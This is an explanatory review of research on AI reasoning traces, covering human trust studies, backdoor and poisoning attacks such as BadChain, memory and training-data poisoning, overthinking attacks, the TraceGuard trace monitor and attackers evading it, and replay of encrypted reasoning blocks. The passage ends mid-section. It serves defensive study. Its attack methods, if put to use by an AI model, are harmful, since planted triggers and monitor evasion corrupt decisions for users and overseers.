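*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested people who were using an AI to do their own work, rather than marking the AI's. The 559 participants solved ten logic questions in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI chat next to each question. The researchers picked questions on which the models themselves scored five out of ten. One group got only the model's answers. Another read the full reasoning trace and then pressed a button if they wanted the answer, and a third got a summary of the trace together with the answer. Before the study, the researchers registered a prediction that both the full trace and the summary would improve scores.

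| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The full-trace group did significantly worse than both of the others, but it also used a different model. GPT-5 does not expose its raw trace, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, for that group and GPT-5 for the other two. Matching the two models' scores on the ten questions removes only part of the problem, because participants could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and the smaller model may have answered those less well or written more confusingly. The button was another difference between the groups. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both confounds, and the loss of 0.7 of a question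 could be due to the trace, the model or the interface.

The same problem affects the finding that full traces led to the most overconfidence. All three groups gave nearly the same estimate of their own scores, so the full-trace group's larger gap between estimated and actual scores comes entirely from its lower actual score. If the weaker model caused that low score, it also caused the extra overconfidence.

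The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary had no detectable effect on scores and did not significantly change overestimation, but people who saw it trusted the assistant more and enjoyed using it more. This gives providers a reason to show summaries, but it is also a small warning for people who need to get the answer right, because trust rose with no detectable improvement in scores.

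In every group, people's estimates of their scores barely correlated with their actual scores (0.07 to 0.10). Those who said they carefully plan and monitor their thinking overestimated slightly more than the rest. Since the answer-only group overestimated by 1.74 questions, most of this overconfidence cannot come from reading traces.

### Why fluent text might feel like understanding

Fernandes and colleagues attribute their results to processing fluency, the psychological finding that people take the ease of reading something as a sign that they have understood it. A reader who follows the model's steps easily feels that she has worked through the problem herself, and takes credit for the model's competence. One participant wrote that the chatbot "guided me step by step" and increased their confidence in choosing the right answer.

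The researchers tested this idea with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. They included both trust in the AI and "hedonic appeal", meaning how interesting and exciting people found the interaction. With both in the analysis, only hedonic appeal was significantly linked to overestimation. For full traces, it accounted for 0.067 of the roughly 0.34 standard deviations of overestimation, or about a fifth.

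This is fairly weak support for the mechanism. Nobody measured how easy the text was to read, and people rated their enjoyment after finishing the task, so those who thought they had done well may have given higher ratings because of that. Some participants did not find the full traces fluent, with about 10% describing them as a burden and one calling the responses "so incredibly long". Fluency is a better explanation for the exam study, where a polished argument by a different model seemed to explain R1's answer better than R1's own trace did.

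Participants' accounts suggest that how they used the model also matters. In the full-trace group, 35% said they mostly took the model's answers, and 21% said they worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the group shown summaries, the figures were 28% and 29%.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

A claims handler may have information the assistant lacks, perhaps from a phone call with the homeowner. She should then be able to overrule the assistant, and seeing its reasoning might help her notice what it leaves out. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 752 people who played hiring managers.

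Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. Who should be hired was determined by a formula that gave personality the most weight. Participants learned the pattern from ten past decisions, then judged 20 candidates without the personality scores in the first phase and 20 more with them in the second. The AI never had access to those scores, and the researchers told participants this before the second phase. The researchers had set the formula's weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first phase and less accurate in the second.

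For every candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and decided again. One group saw the recommendation after a message that the AI was thinking, while the other two also saw a brief or an extensive version of its reasoning. In the second phase, final decisions agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time without reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. So people who saw reasoning of either length deferred to the AI about four percentage points more often, even though they knew it lacked the most important fact.

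The claim that reasoning crowds out people's own knowledge rests on another comparison. Having the personality scores improved accuracy by 18.2 points when people saw no reasoning, by 16.2 points with brief reasoning and by 15.0 with extensive reasoning. But these figures are second-phase accuracy minus first-phase accuracy, so they also shrink if people do better in the first phase. Chen and colleagues say that people shown reasoning did do modestly better in that phase, because following the AI was a good idea then. Part of the difference between the groups therefore comes from a higher starting point, not from worse use of what people knew. The extra agreement with the AI in the second phase is better evidence of harm, although people in every group still made good use of the personality scores.

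The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and participants saw only the rewrite. For the extensive version, they told the model to give three reasons supporting the final decision, in the first person, as though working the problem out on the spot. Participants were therefore reading an argument for the recommendation, presented as a train of thought. The result probably applies better to tidy summaries than to long traces full of doubts and corrections.

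### Which mistakes people notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people whether a model's reasoning contained an error, whereas the studies so far measure whether people accept an answer. Each participant saw one image with a short social scenario, the model's reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some chains of reasoning intact. In others, they removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction, or added a detail that was in neither the image nor the text.

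People reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the intact chains. Six models given the same task also had the most trouble with missing steps. This is a problem because missing steps were the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that the six models had produced unaided, appearing in 56% to 68% of chains. The difficulty of spotting missing steps is also a reason to worry about summaries, which leave out steps on purpose.

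(Some of the removed steps may have seemed too obvious to need stating. A reader who fills one in correctly has not made much of a mistake.)

People who missed an error went on to trust the system about as much as people who had read an intact chain, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23 out of 7. Those who noticed the error gave it 1.99. Park and colleagues also emphasise that participants found fewer flaws when they agreed with the verdict. Their breakdown by verdict suggests a slightly different reading. Half the verdicts matched the benchmark's label and half did not, and participants agreed far more with the matching ones:

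| Reasoning shown | Error reported, verdict matches the label | Error reported, verdict does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

When people disagreed with the verdict, they reported more errors in all the reasoning, including reasoning that had none. After subtracting false alarms, the detection rate for contradictions was 51 points when people agreed with the verdict and 55 when they disagreed. For missing steps, it fell from 27 points to 21. Disagreement seems to have made readers more suspicious in general, without making them much better at telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning.

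The layout of the reasoning may also affect how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions in six formats. Some of the solutions contained a single planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating the error in plain step-by-step traces. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct traces, and to high trust combined with little willingness to check. A team that chooses a format by asking users what they like could therefore end up with one that makes them worse at checking.

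### Attempts to improve people's judgement

Showing people arguments for and against an answer was the most promising remedy in the exam study, because participants then accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues compare this to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths against its weaknesses. V3 could write these arguments without knowing whether the answer was right. In the paper's example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer lists mistakes someone could have made, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor of one half. The list may remind readers that the answer could be wrong, but it contains no evidence that it is.

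The value of showing people arguments for both sides depends on how often the AI is wrong. People who saw both sides rejected more wrong answers than people who saw traces (53% against 46%) but also accepted fewer right ones (68% against 75%). With half the answers wrong, these differences cancel out. If the AI were right 90% of the time and these rates stayed the same, people would judge 66% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 72% with traces. They would judge 90% correctly if they simply accepted every answer. Two-sided arguments make more sense where a wrong approval does much more harm than a needless second look, as it might with a large insurance claim.

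Changing the tone of the reasoning takes less work. Park and colleagues rewrote their chains in different tones, and 50% of people reported an error when the wording was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system barely changed. Most of the difference comes from the confident wording, so removing "clearly" and "without doubt" may help more than adding "perhaps". However, these averages appear to include the intact chains, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

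Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, added one sentence about the model's certainty to the end of its reasoning on fact-checking questions. Their 68 participants accepted the answer 96% of the time when the reasoning expressed confidence, 91% when it expressed neither confidence nor doubt, and 84% when it expressed doubt. They also accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with a planted flaw. The researchers added the sentences to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so doubtful wording lowered acceptance even though it did not indicate whether the reasoning was sound. Such wording would improve judgement only if models expressed more doubt when they were more likely to be wrong. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference, though each of those groups had only 22 or 23 people.

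Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own reasoning before showing them the model's. They did not test this as a remedy, although their full-trace condition had a button meant to give people a chance to form an answer first, and that group scored lowest. Chen and colleagues' experiment is more informative because every participant had to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's. The displayed reasoning still increased agreement with the AI, so deciding first is not enough to remove the effect. It may reduce it, but testing that would require a comparison group that saw the AI's recommendation straight away.

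People who answer a question before reading an AI's analysis can benefit from the analysis. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% after they read an AI's analysis. In 59% of cases, they did not change their belief in their answer at all. Some of those who did change their belief said they regarded the AI as an expert source, a reason that would apply equally well to a bad analysis.

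Another approach is to give readers evidence they can check. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that answers questions about research papers and links each claim to its evidence. In a study with 26 participants, people said they trusted the model less when they used the interface, but the researchers found no significant change in how much they relied on the model's answers. A trust questionnaire alone may therefore not show whether such a remedy changes what people accept.

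## Planted text that changes the reasoning steps

The flaws in the user studies were either a model's own mistakes or errors researchers inserted to see whether readers would notice. People with something to gain can insert flaws too. In a simple case, the forged policy amendment in the plumber's invoice gives the assistant a false fact about the excess. Other attacks plant a faulty way of reasoning, which the assistant then applies to claims the attacker may never have seen.

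### Poisoned worked examples

Developers often put a few worked examples in a prompt, each with a question, reasoning steps and an answer, to show the model how to handle new questions. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use these examples to insert a step into the model's own reasoning. Some of the examples in the attack contained a trigger (a word or phrase irrelevant to the problem) and an extra, bogus step that led to a wrong answer. When the trigger appeared in a new question, the model usually wrote the bogus step into its trace and changed its answer to match.

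Suppose the insurer bought its assistant's prompt from a supplier, and the prompt includes eight settled claims as examples. Three involve the same repair firm, and their reasoning includes an extra step that adds a 20% allowance for specialist materials after subtracting the excess. The policy contains no such allowance. When the kitchen claim arrives with an invoice from that firm, the assistant checks the cover, the exclusion and the notice period correctly, subtracts £500 from £4,200, adds 20% to the £3,700 and approves £4,440. It handles other firms' invoices correctly, so the insurer could test it on hundreds of old claims without finding anything wrong.

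This works partly because a model continues the pattern of the text it is given, which is also why honest examples help. Here the pattern is that the allowance follows whenever the firm is mentioned. The trace also feeds into later passes, which process the 20% just like the correct subtraction before it. The model could check the allowance against the policy, but nothing requires it to.

Xiang and colleagues tested how much the bogus step matters by leaving it out. When the examples contained only the trigger and a wrong answer, the attack succeeded on at most 18.3% of questions for any model and task. With the step included, average success across six sets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems was 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4. They argue that a few examples cannot teach a model to reject a coherent chain of reasoning because of an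 irrelevant phrase, whereas the bogus step extends the chain and gives a reason for the new answer. When they asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger, it usually described a special operation if the examples contained the step, and said the trigger had no significant role if they didn't.

In *SLIP*, Wu, Wen and colleagues found a similar effect from malicious instructions hidden in an application's system prompt. In what they call "cognitive override", the trigger dominates the reasoning and suppresses the context that matters for the task.

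With ordinary prompting and one of the two kinds of trigger, GPT-4 followed the planted step on 97.0% of grade-school word problems and gave the exact wrong answer the attacker wanted on 89.0%. To reach that answer, the model also had to get the rest of the problem right. On a harder mathematics test, the figures were 82.4% and 47.1%.

The attack was also easier to notice on weaker models. Without the trigger, GPT-4's accuracy on word problems barely changed (from 91.2% to 90.9%), but GPT-3.5's accuracy on the harder test fell from 59.6% to 42.6%, a drop that ordinary testing would probably reveal.

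Xiang and colleagues tried two defences that scramble the examples before they reach the model. Shuffling the order of the steps cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on word problems from 97.0% to 37.7%, but also cut accuracy on clean prompts from 91.2% to 83.6%. Shuffling all the words in the steps almost eliminated the attack, but accuracy fell to 53.5%. An insurer would do better to spend an afternoon checking the eight examples against its own policy.

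The attacker needs a lot of access. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) points out that this type of attack requires intercepting the user's input, controlling the system prompt or supplying the examples while the application is running. A supplier who writes the prompt and colludes with a repair firm has that access, but an ordinary claimant does not.

### Other entry points

Retrieved documents are easier for outsiders to reach. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of backdoors that exploit reasoning, describes an attack that adds documents with fabricated chains of reasoning to a knowledge base. The documents imitate how the model reasons, which makes the model more likely to accept their false information and continue their logic. If the insurance assistant looks up repair guides on the web, one of them could contain a step-by-step argument that slow leaks count as sudden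 ones.

The text can also outlast the session in which it arrived. Chu describes how a malicious document from a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. One attack that Chu cites planted false memories using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2%. Chu also argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. For instance, a filter on claimants' uploads would not detect a false memory that the assistant saved last month.

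An attacker may instead pass text off as the model's own earlier reasoning. Many applications store a conversation and send it back to the model at each turn, so anyone who can edit the stored copy can change what the model appears to have concluded. Some providers return encrypted reasoning for developers to send back, which raises the separate problem of replay. Hu and colleagues describe an attack in which small errors near the start of a trace spread through later steps and lead to a coherent but wrong answer.

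Models sometimes recover from such changes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that alters a model's own trace partway through and lets it continue. It found that both factual errors and changes of style can impair recovery, and that there is a trade-off between robustness and the amount of computation. It also recommends training models to preserve appropriate doubt, which could help them catch false steps in their earlier reasoning.

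### Poisoned training data

Bad reasoning that a model learns from its training data can affect its output whatever prompt the insurer uses. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, found that planting it is harder than it looks if the attacker changes only the reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a public set of reasoning examples mixed with poisoned ones. The poisoned examples had normal questions and answers, but their traces began on one problem and switched to a different, similar-looking one, roughly as if the assistant started on the burst pipe and ended up assessing a flood.

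In the most heavily poisoned version, 63.75% of traces on the targeted problems ended on the wrong problem, but only 14% of answers were for the wrong problem. The model still answered 68% of the original problems correctly, compared with 73% in the least poisoned version, where none of the traces switched problems.

Foerster and colleagues suggest that reasoning models can correct planted errors by reasoning about them, but only 17 of 680 traces openly debated the mismatch, and one of those still settled on the wrong problem. Much more often, the model returned to the original problem when it began its answer, as if it had ignored the trace. Training may have taught it to do this, because every poisoned example paired bad reasoning with a good answer.

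So the attack rarely changed the answers largely because the traces were unfaithful. That protects the homeowner's settlement, but an auditor who reads the trace would find an assessment of a flood that never happened. The low figure for answers also depends on the attacker not changing the training answers. When Foerster and colleagues also corrupted the training answers for one of the problems, 84% of the model's answers to that problem were wrong in the intended way.

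Removing the poisoned examples from the training data is also difficult. Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to look for logical inconsistencies in the training examples. It flagged 63.8% of the poisoned examples in one set but also 43.9% of the harmless ones, because harmless reasoning traces contain many detours and mistakes.

### Wasted computation and missing reasoning

Some attackers want the model to reason for as long as possible, whatever it concludes, which costs the insurer money and slows the service for everyone else. Hu and colleagues describe backdoors that make a model write excessively long traces, with a trigger that the attacker can tune. Other attacks have the same effect but use misleading background material in the prompt.

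Wang and colleagues, who include progress towards an answer in their definition of reasoning safety, measured two such attacks on small open-weight reasoning models. One, called Deadlock, uses crafted token embeddings (the numbers that represent tokens inside the network) to lock a model into repeating itself. Under this attack, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote an average of 8,192 tokens, presumably the output limit, for each common-sense question and ran for more than 428 seconds. A limit on output length would restrict the wasted computation, but the user would still get no useful answer.

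Hu and colleagues also describe the opposite kind of attack, which makes a model skip its reasoning and answer immediately. This saves the insurer money but leaves no reasoning for a trace checker to examine.

### The errors that each attack leaves behind

The 2,429 traces that Wang and colleagues annotated consist of 1,069 with ordinary mistakes and 1,360 from four attacks. For each trace, the annotators marked the first error and its type. Ordinary mistakes were mostly logical fallacies and calculation errors. The attacks produced quite different patterns:

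| Attack | What the attacker plants | Traces | Most common first error | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain | A bogus step in worked examples | 544 | Goal deviation, 91.7% | – |
| Preemptive answer | A wrong answer ahead of the reasoning | 376 | Premature conclusion, 67.0% | Calculation error, 24.5% |
| OverThink | Misleading background passages | 200 | Misinterpretation, 76.5% | Goal deviation, 22.5% |
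| Deadlock | Crafted token embeddings | 240 | Reasoning loop, 56.2% | Misinterpretation, 31.2% |

These patterns make sense because a model that already has an answer in its prompt tends to skip the work or change the arithmetic to match it, and a bogus step leads the reasoning away from the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in loops, drift and premature conclusions could indicate manipulation, since these are less common in ordinary mistakes.

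The patterns may be less distinctive outside this corpus. Each attack ran on its own selection of models and questions, which could account for some of the differences. All the BadChain traces are answers to grade-school word problems, where an extra operation at the end is plainly irrelevant. A 20% materials allowance in an insurance claim looks more like a misreading of the policy, and an annotator might well classify it as one.

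Wang and colleagues also tested the first two attacks on newer models with no monitor in place. On 200 word problems, BadChain succeeded 89.0% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 82.0% against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so the 2024 attack still works. Planting only a wrong answer succeeded 15.0% and 18.0% of the time, respectively, which agrees with Xiang and colleagues' finding that a wrong answer needs a step to support it.

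### Why content filters miss them

A content filter looks for things such as abuse, dangerous instructions or private data, and "Add 20% for specialist materials" is none of these. The sentence is wrong only because this policy doesn't provide for the extra 20%, so to catch it, a filter has to know what the policy covers and follow the argument.

Filters for prompt injection, meaning planted text that tries to redirect a model, are trained to recognize typical malicious instructions. They can also miss a planted step in a reasoning trace, because the model has reworded it by then. Wang and colleagues tested one such filter, PIGuard, on 600 flawed traces, and it located the first bad step in 4.67% of them. The test was a hard one for PIGuard, which was built to inspect prompts.

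When PIGuard was allowed to interrupt the model, it reduced BadChain's success against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 89.0% to 31.5%, but probably only because it interrupted very often. It flagged about a third of the correct traces in one collection and two thirds in another, and it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 82% to 55%.

### TraceGuard

TraceGuard, the defence that treats every trace as untrusted input, checks whether each step has support. It is a small model that reads a finished trace, labels every step as supported or unsupported, and then gives a verdict on the whole. A step can fail because it is wrong in itself or because it relies on an earlier step that failed. In the kitchen claim, the 20% allowance should fail, and so should the £4,440, even though the multiplication is correct. (This assumes that the checker gets the policy without the poisoned examples.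 If it treats the examples as authoritative, it may accept the allowance too.)

The checker's developers built 4,000 training audits from public sets of common-sense and arithmetic questions. Some of the reasoning traces were sound, while others contained a rule activated by a hidden trigger, a fallacious argument, or a justification for an answer fixed in advance. Two independent models had to agree on each audit, and people then reviewed a selection. The developers also varied whether the first bad step came early, midway or late in the trace, so that the checker could not succeed by guessing where errors usually occur.

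In the first stage of training, the checker learned to imitate the format of these audits but did not always learn to check the reasoning. One problem required 813 minus 125, but the trace had a plus in place of the minus. The checker missed the change, apparently because the surrounding words sounded like a normal derivation, and then accepted the arithmetic that followed. It also raised false alarms on 9% to 22% of sound traces, depending on the underlying model.

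The second stage used reinforcement learning. The model wrote many audits of the same trace and received higher rewards for those that found the bad steps, reached the right verdict and gave a verdict that matched the steps they flagged. Missing an attack carried a larger penalty than raising a false alarm, but the false alarm rate still fell to between 7% and 14%.

On 4,100 test traces, a four-billion-parameter version scored between 91 and 95 out of 100 for detecting the three kinds of attack. Missed attacks and false alarms both lower the score, and a verdict counts only if every step label is also right. The much larger gpt-oss-20b, which did not have this training, scored between 32 and 42.

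GPT-5.6-Terra, however, scored above 99 when given only suitable instructions, though its score may be inflated because the developers also used it to generate traces. TraceGuard's advantages are therefore mainly practical. It runs on a single graphics card, begins to respond in under 50 milliseconds, and lets the insurer check a trace without sending the homeowner's diagnosis to another company.

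An insurer would still have several reasons for caution. The four-billion-parameter version has a false-alarm rate of about 7%, so if one claim in 1,000 contains an attack, staff would get about 70 false alarms for each real attack. Insurance is also a new subject for this version, and detection can get much worse on new subjects. When the developers trained it only on common-sense questions, its detection score on symbolic puzzles fell by 48 points. Attackers can also adapt. An automated attacker that could rewrite each trace up to 20 times and see only the verdict got past this version in 27% of runs and a smaller version in 38%. The untrained models failed in at least 80% of runs.

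TraceGuard is not designed to stop overlong reasoning. It also cannot detect an influence that does not appear in the trace, such as the colleague's note that influenced the £3,700 settlement.

### Whether reasoning makes a model easier to attack

Xiang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. GPT-4 was the most accurate of their four models and the easiest to attack, but GPT-3.5 solved more problems than PaLM 2 and was slightly less susceptible. Their more persuasive evidence comes from taking the majority answer of ten attempts, which normally makes a model more reliable. The attack was at least as successful with this method in 41 of 48 comparisons. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a separate benchmark of backdoor attacks in which stronger reasoners were also more vulnerable.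 This is plausible for attacks that teach by example, because a model that is good at learning methods from examples will also learn bad ones.

The picture is more mixed for attacks in general. Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, ran 35 attacks on three reasoning models and three conventional models from the same families. Overall, the attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the others, but the results varied widely by type:

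| Type of attack | Conventional models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a prompt that works | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Malicious text at the end of a prompt | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play that asks the model to ignore its rules | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Control codes that can hijack a terminal | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Prompt injection | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 84.4% | 65.5% |
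| Requests for harmful web scripts | 33.1% | 4.4% |

Krishna and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which reasoning helps models recognise openly malicious requests but exposes them to subtler ones. The evidence for that added exposure is weak, because the two largest increases each come from a single attack and the results for both attacks differ between model families. The automated search succeeded 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek's conventional model and 81.5% against its reasoning model, but in the Llama family its success rate was lower against the reasoning model (25.9%) than the conventional one (48.1%).

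The models in each pair also differ in ways other than reasoning. NVIDIA's Llama reasoning model has 49 billion parameters, while Meta's conventional one has 70 billion. Qwen's conventional model is specialized for coding. Safety training could account for much of the improvement on malware and web scripts.

Most of these attacks try to make a model break its rules rather than corrupt a settlement. Prompt injection is the closest to the insurer's problem. The Qwen and Llama reasoning models each resisted it 14 points better than their non-reasoning counterparts, but DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its counterpart. More than half of the injection attempts against reasoning models still succeeded, so switching to one would not by itself protect the insurer from a forged amendment in an invoice.

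## Encrypted reasoning blocks that could be replayed elsewhere

Providers that hide their models' reasoning encrypt it before it leaves their servers, which partly defends against attackers who edit stored conversations. The encryption should keep the reasoning secret and ensure that a model continues only from reasoning that belongs at that point in that conversation. In 2026 it became clear that providers had neglected the second requirement.

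### Why providers hide traces but still send them out

Providers hide traces partly to prevent copying. Competitors can train a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), and traces are especially useful for this because they show how to reach an answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns the same month, according to Just Security.

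Traces can also contain sensitive material, such as an application's confidential instructions or the homeowner's diagnosis.

Hiding the trace does not fully prevent copying. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible traces from only the question, the answer and the summary. A small Qwen model trained on traces reconstructed from GPT-5 mini's outputs solved 77.6% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 56.8% when trained on the answers and summaries alone. A competitor can train on such reconstructions, but an auditor can't use them to find out what the model actually wrote.

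Despite all this, providers send the reasoning to customers because an application can need several requests to finish one task. The insurer's software sends its requests through an application programming interface (API). Suppose the assistant checks the cover and the exclusion, then asks for the excess and stops. The software looks up the £500 and sends it in a new request, but the model cannot continue its reasoning unless someone has kept the trace.

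The provider could keep the reasoning, but some customers don't want that. OpenAI promises eligible customers that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). It therefore lets these customers request an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which their software stores and returns on the next turn. Anthropic includes such a copy in each of its "thinking blocks". Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes Google's version as a "save state", and Gemini 3 models return an error if a required signature is missing.

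### What the encryption guarantees

These blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which makes data unreadable and also reveals tampering. The provider holds a secret key $k$. From the reasoning $m$, it computes a scrambled text $c$ and a short tag $t$:

$$(c, t) = \mathrm{Enc}_k(m)$$

When the block comes back, the provider uses the key to check that the tag matches the scrambled text. If anyone has changed even one character, the check fails and the provider rejects the block. An attacker can't compute a matching tag without the key.

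But a matching tag proves only that someone with the key made the block and that nobody has changed it since, not that the block is in the right place. A letter from the insurer approving £3,700 is still genuine if someone moves it to another customer's file, and so is a block of reasoning moved from another claim. Sending a genuine message again where it doesn't belong is called a replay.

### Green's experiments

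In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tested both tampering and replay on OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. He had been setting up an agent when he got an error message about a signature in one of Claude's thinking blocks, and he spent a weekend finding out what the signature was for.

Tampering with the encrypted data always produced an error, but both companies accepted unaltered blocks replayed later in the same session, in other sessions, and even in sessions on different accounts. OpenAI also accepted them across different models, while Anthropic was more restrictive. Green concluded that each provider was probably using a single global key for all customers. If so, customers who had chosen zero data retention relied on the same key as everyone else to protect their reasoning.

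Three months earlier, at least some set-ups were already checking which account a block came from. *Incident Report* (Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes failures in LiteLLM, software that distributes requests among several model deployments. When LiteLLM sent an OpenAI block to a deployment belonging to a different organisation, the request failed with a message that the organisation's identifier did not match. Kankute and colleagues attribute the failure to separate keys for each organisation, but a single key with a label inside each block identifying the organisation could produce the same message. It is unclear how Green's replays got past any such check.

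A provider may accept a replayed block without the model using it. In Green's tests, replayed blocks only occasionally had a visible effect. In one case, Green took a block from a GPT-5.5 session that had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it in a new session on another account. The model there produced the same number, although it appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

Green could not turn this into a serious leak. When he told a model to think about a secret but not reveal it, the model mostly followed the instruction, even after he moved the block to another session. He also warned developers that if users of a chat application can insert structured data into the stored conversation, they may be able to insert a reasoning block of their own, with unpredictable effects on the model.

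Green reported his results to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and by the time Green sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called this a fine decision, though he still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies acknowledged the report, and the attacks in it no longer work.

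### Tying a block to its place

The usual remedy for replay is to include the context in the tamper check. Many forms of authenticated encryption accept extra data $a$, which the tag covers although the block doesn't have to contain it:

$$(c, t) = \mathrm{Enc}_k(m, a), \qquad a = (\text{account}, \text{session}, \text{model}, \text{position})$$

When a block is sent back in a request, the provider recomputes $a$ from that request. If any of the four parts differs, the tag doesn't match, and the block fails the check just as it would if someone had altered the reasoning.

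A provider that keeps no record of the conversation can recognise a block's session and position by computing a hash of everything that came before the block. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes. A block from the flood claim therefore fails in the kitchen claim, because the two conversations begin differently, and a block from turn two fails at turn five.

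Anthropic has published the most detail about its changes. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help article, describes a check on the system prompt, the tools and all messages before a block, and a separate check on the account. In a developer guide with the same title, Anthropic adds limits on which models can read a block. These protections do not yet cover every model and customer:

| Tied to | Example of a replay this stops | Where Anthropic applies it |
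|---|---|---|
| Account | A block from another insurer's assistant | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| Earlier conversation | A block from a different claim, or from another turn of the same claim | All accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| Model | A Fable 5.1 block sent to Opus 5.5 | Each recent model reads blocks only from certain others |

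An insurer that opened its account in 2025 and uses Opus 5.5 therefore gets neither the conversation check nor the account check. It is less clear what protection OpenAI's customers have. The August researchers say that providers have largely fixed the problem by tightening validation, for example by tying blocks to the conversation and the model. But OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no change to encrypted reasoning between August and early November.

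Binding also causes problems for honest customers. Applications often shorten old messages to save space or change the available tools partway through a task, and both now invalidate the blocks that follow. Deleting the homeowner's discharge letter from the insurer's stored conversation has the same effect. Anthropic tells developers who remove private data or injected text to remove every later thinking block as well. This is sensible, since the encrypted reasoning may repeat the diagnosis and the insurer can't read it to check, but the assistant then has to continue without that reasoning.

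If the earlier conversation has changed, Anthropic's API can return an error, but if the account or model is wrong, the API drops the block and Claude answers without it. If the lost block noted that the joint "had been weeping for a while", the assistant might never return to the exclusion for slow leaks, and the insurer would still get a normal-looking decision. The API's response can list dropped blocks, so the insurer should at least log that list.

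Even complete binding would leave some problems. Someone who controls the stored conversation could cut off its end and resume from an earlier turn, because everything before the remaining blocks would be unchanged. A forged policy amendment in an invoice would still mislead the assistant, and the resulting block would be genuine. The model also has to read the decrypted reasoning to continue it, so it could still reveal that reasoning in its answer. Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse attempts to elicit their internal reasoning, but a refusal is a much weaker barrier than encryption.

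Binding doesn't help the ombudsman in the homeowner's dispute either, because only the provider can check these blocks. Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, but Green's tests suggest that the field Anthropic calls a "signature" does not contain one. To prove where a trace came from, the insurer would need the provider's cooperation, or a different system in which the provider signs a record that outsiders can verify.

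### What length and timing reveal

Encryption hides a block's contents but not its length. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, and anyone using a chat window can time the response.

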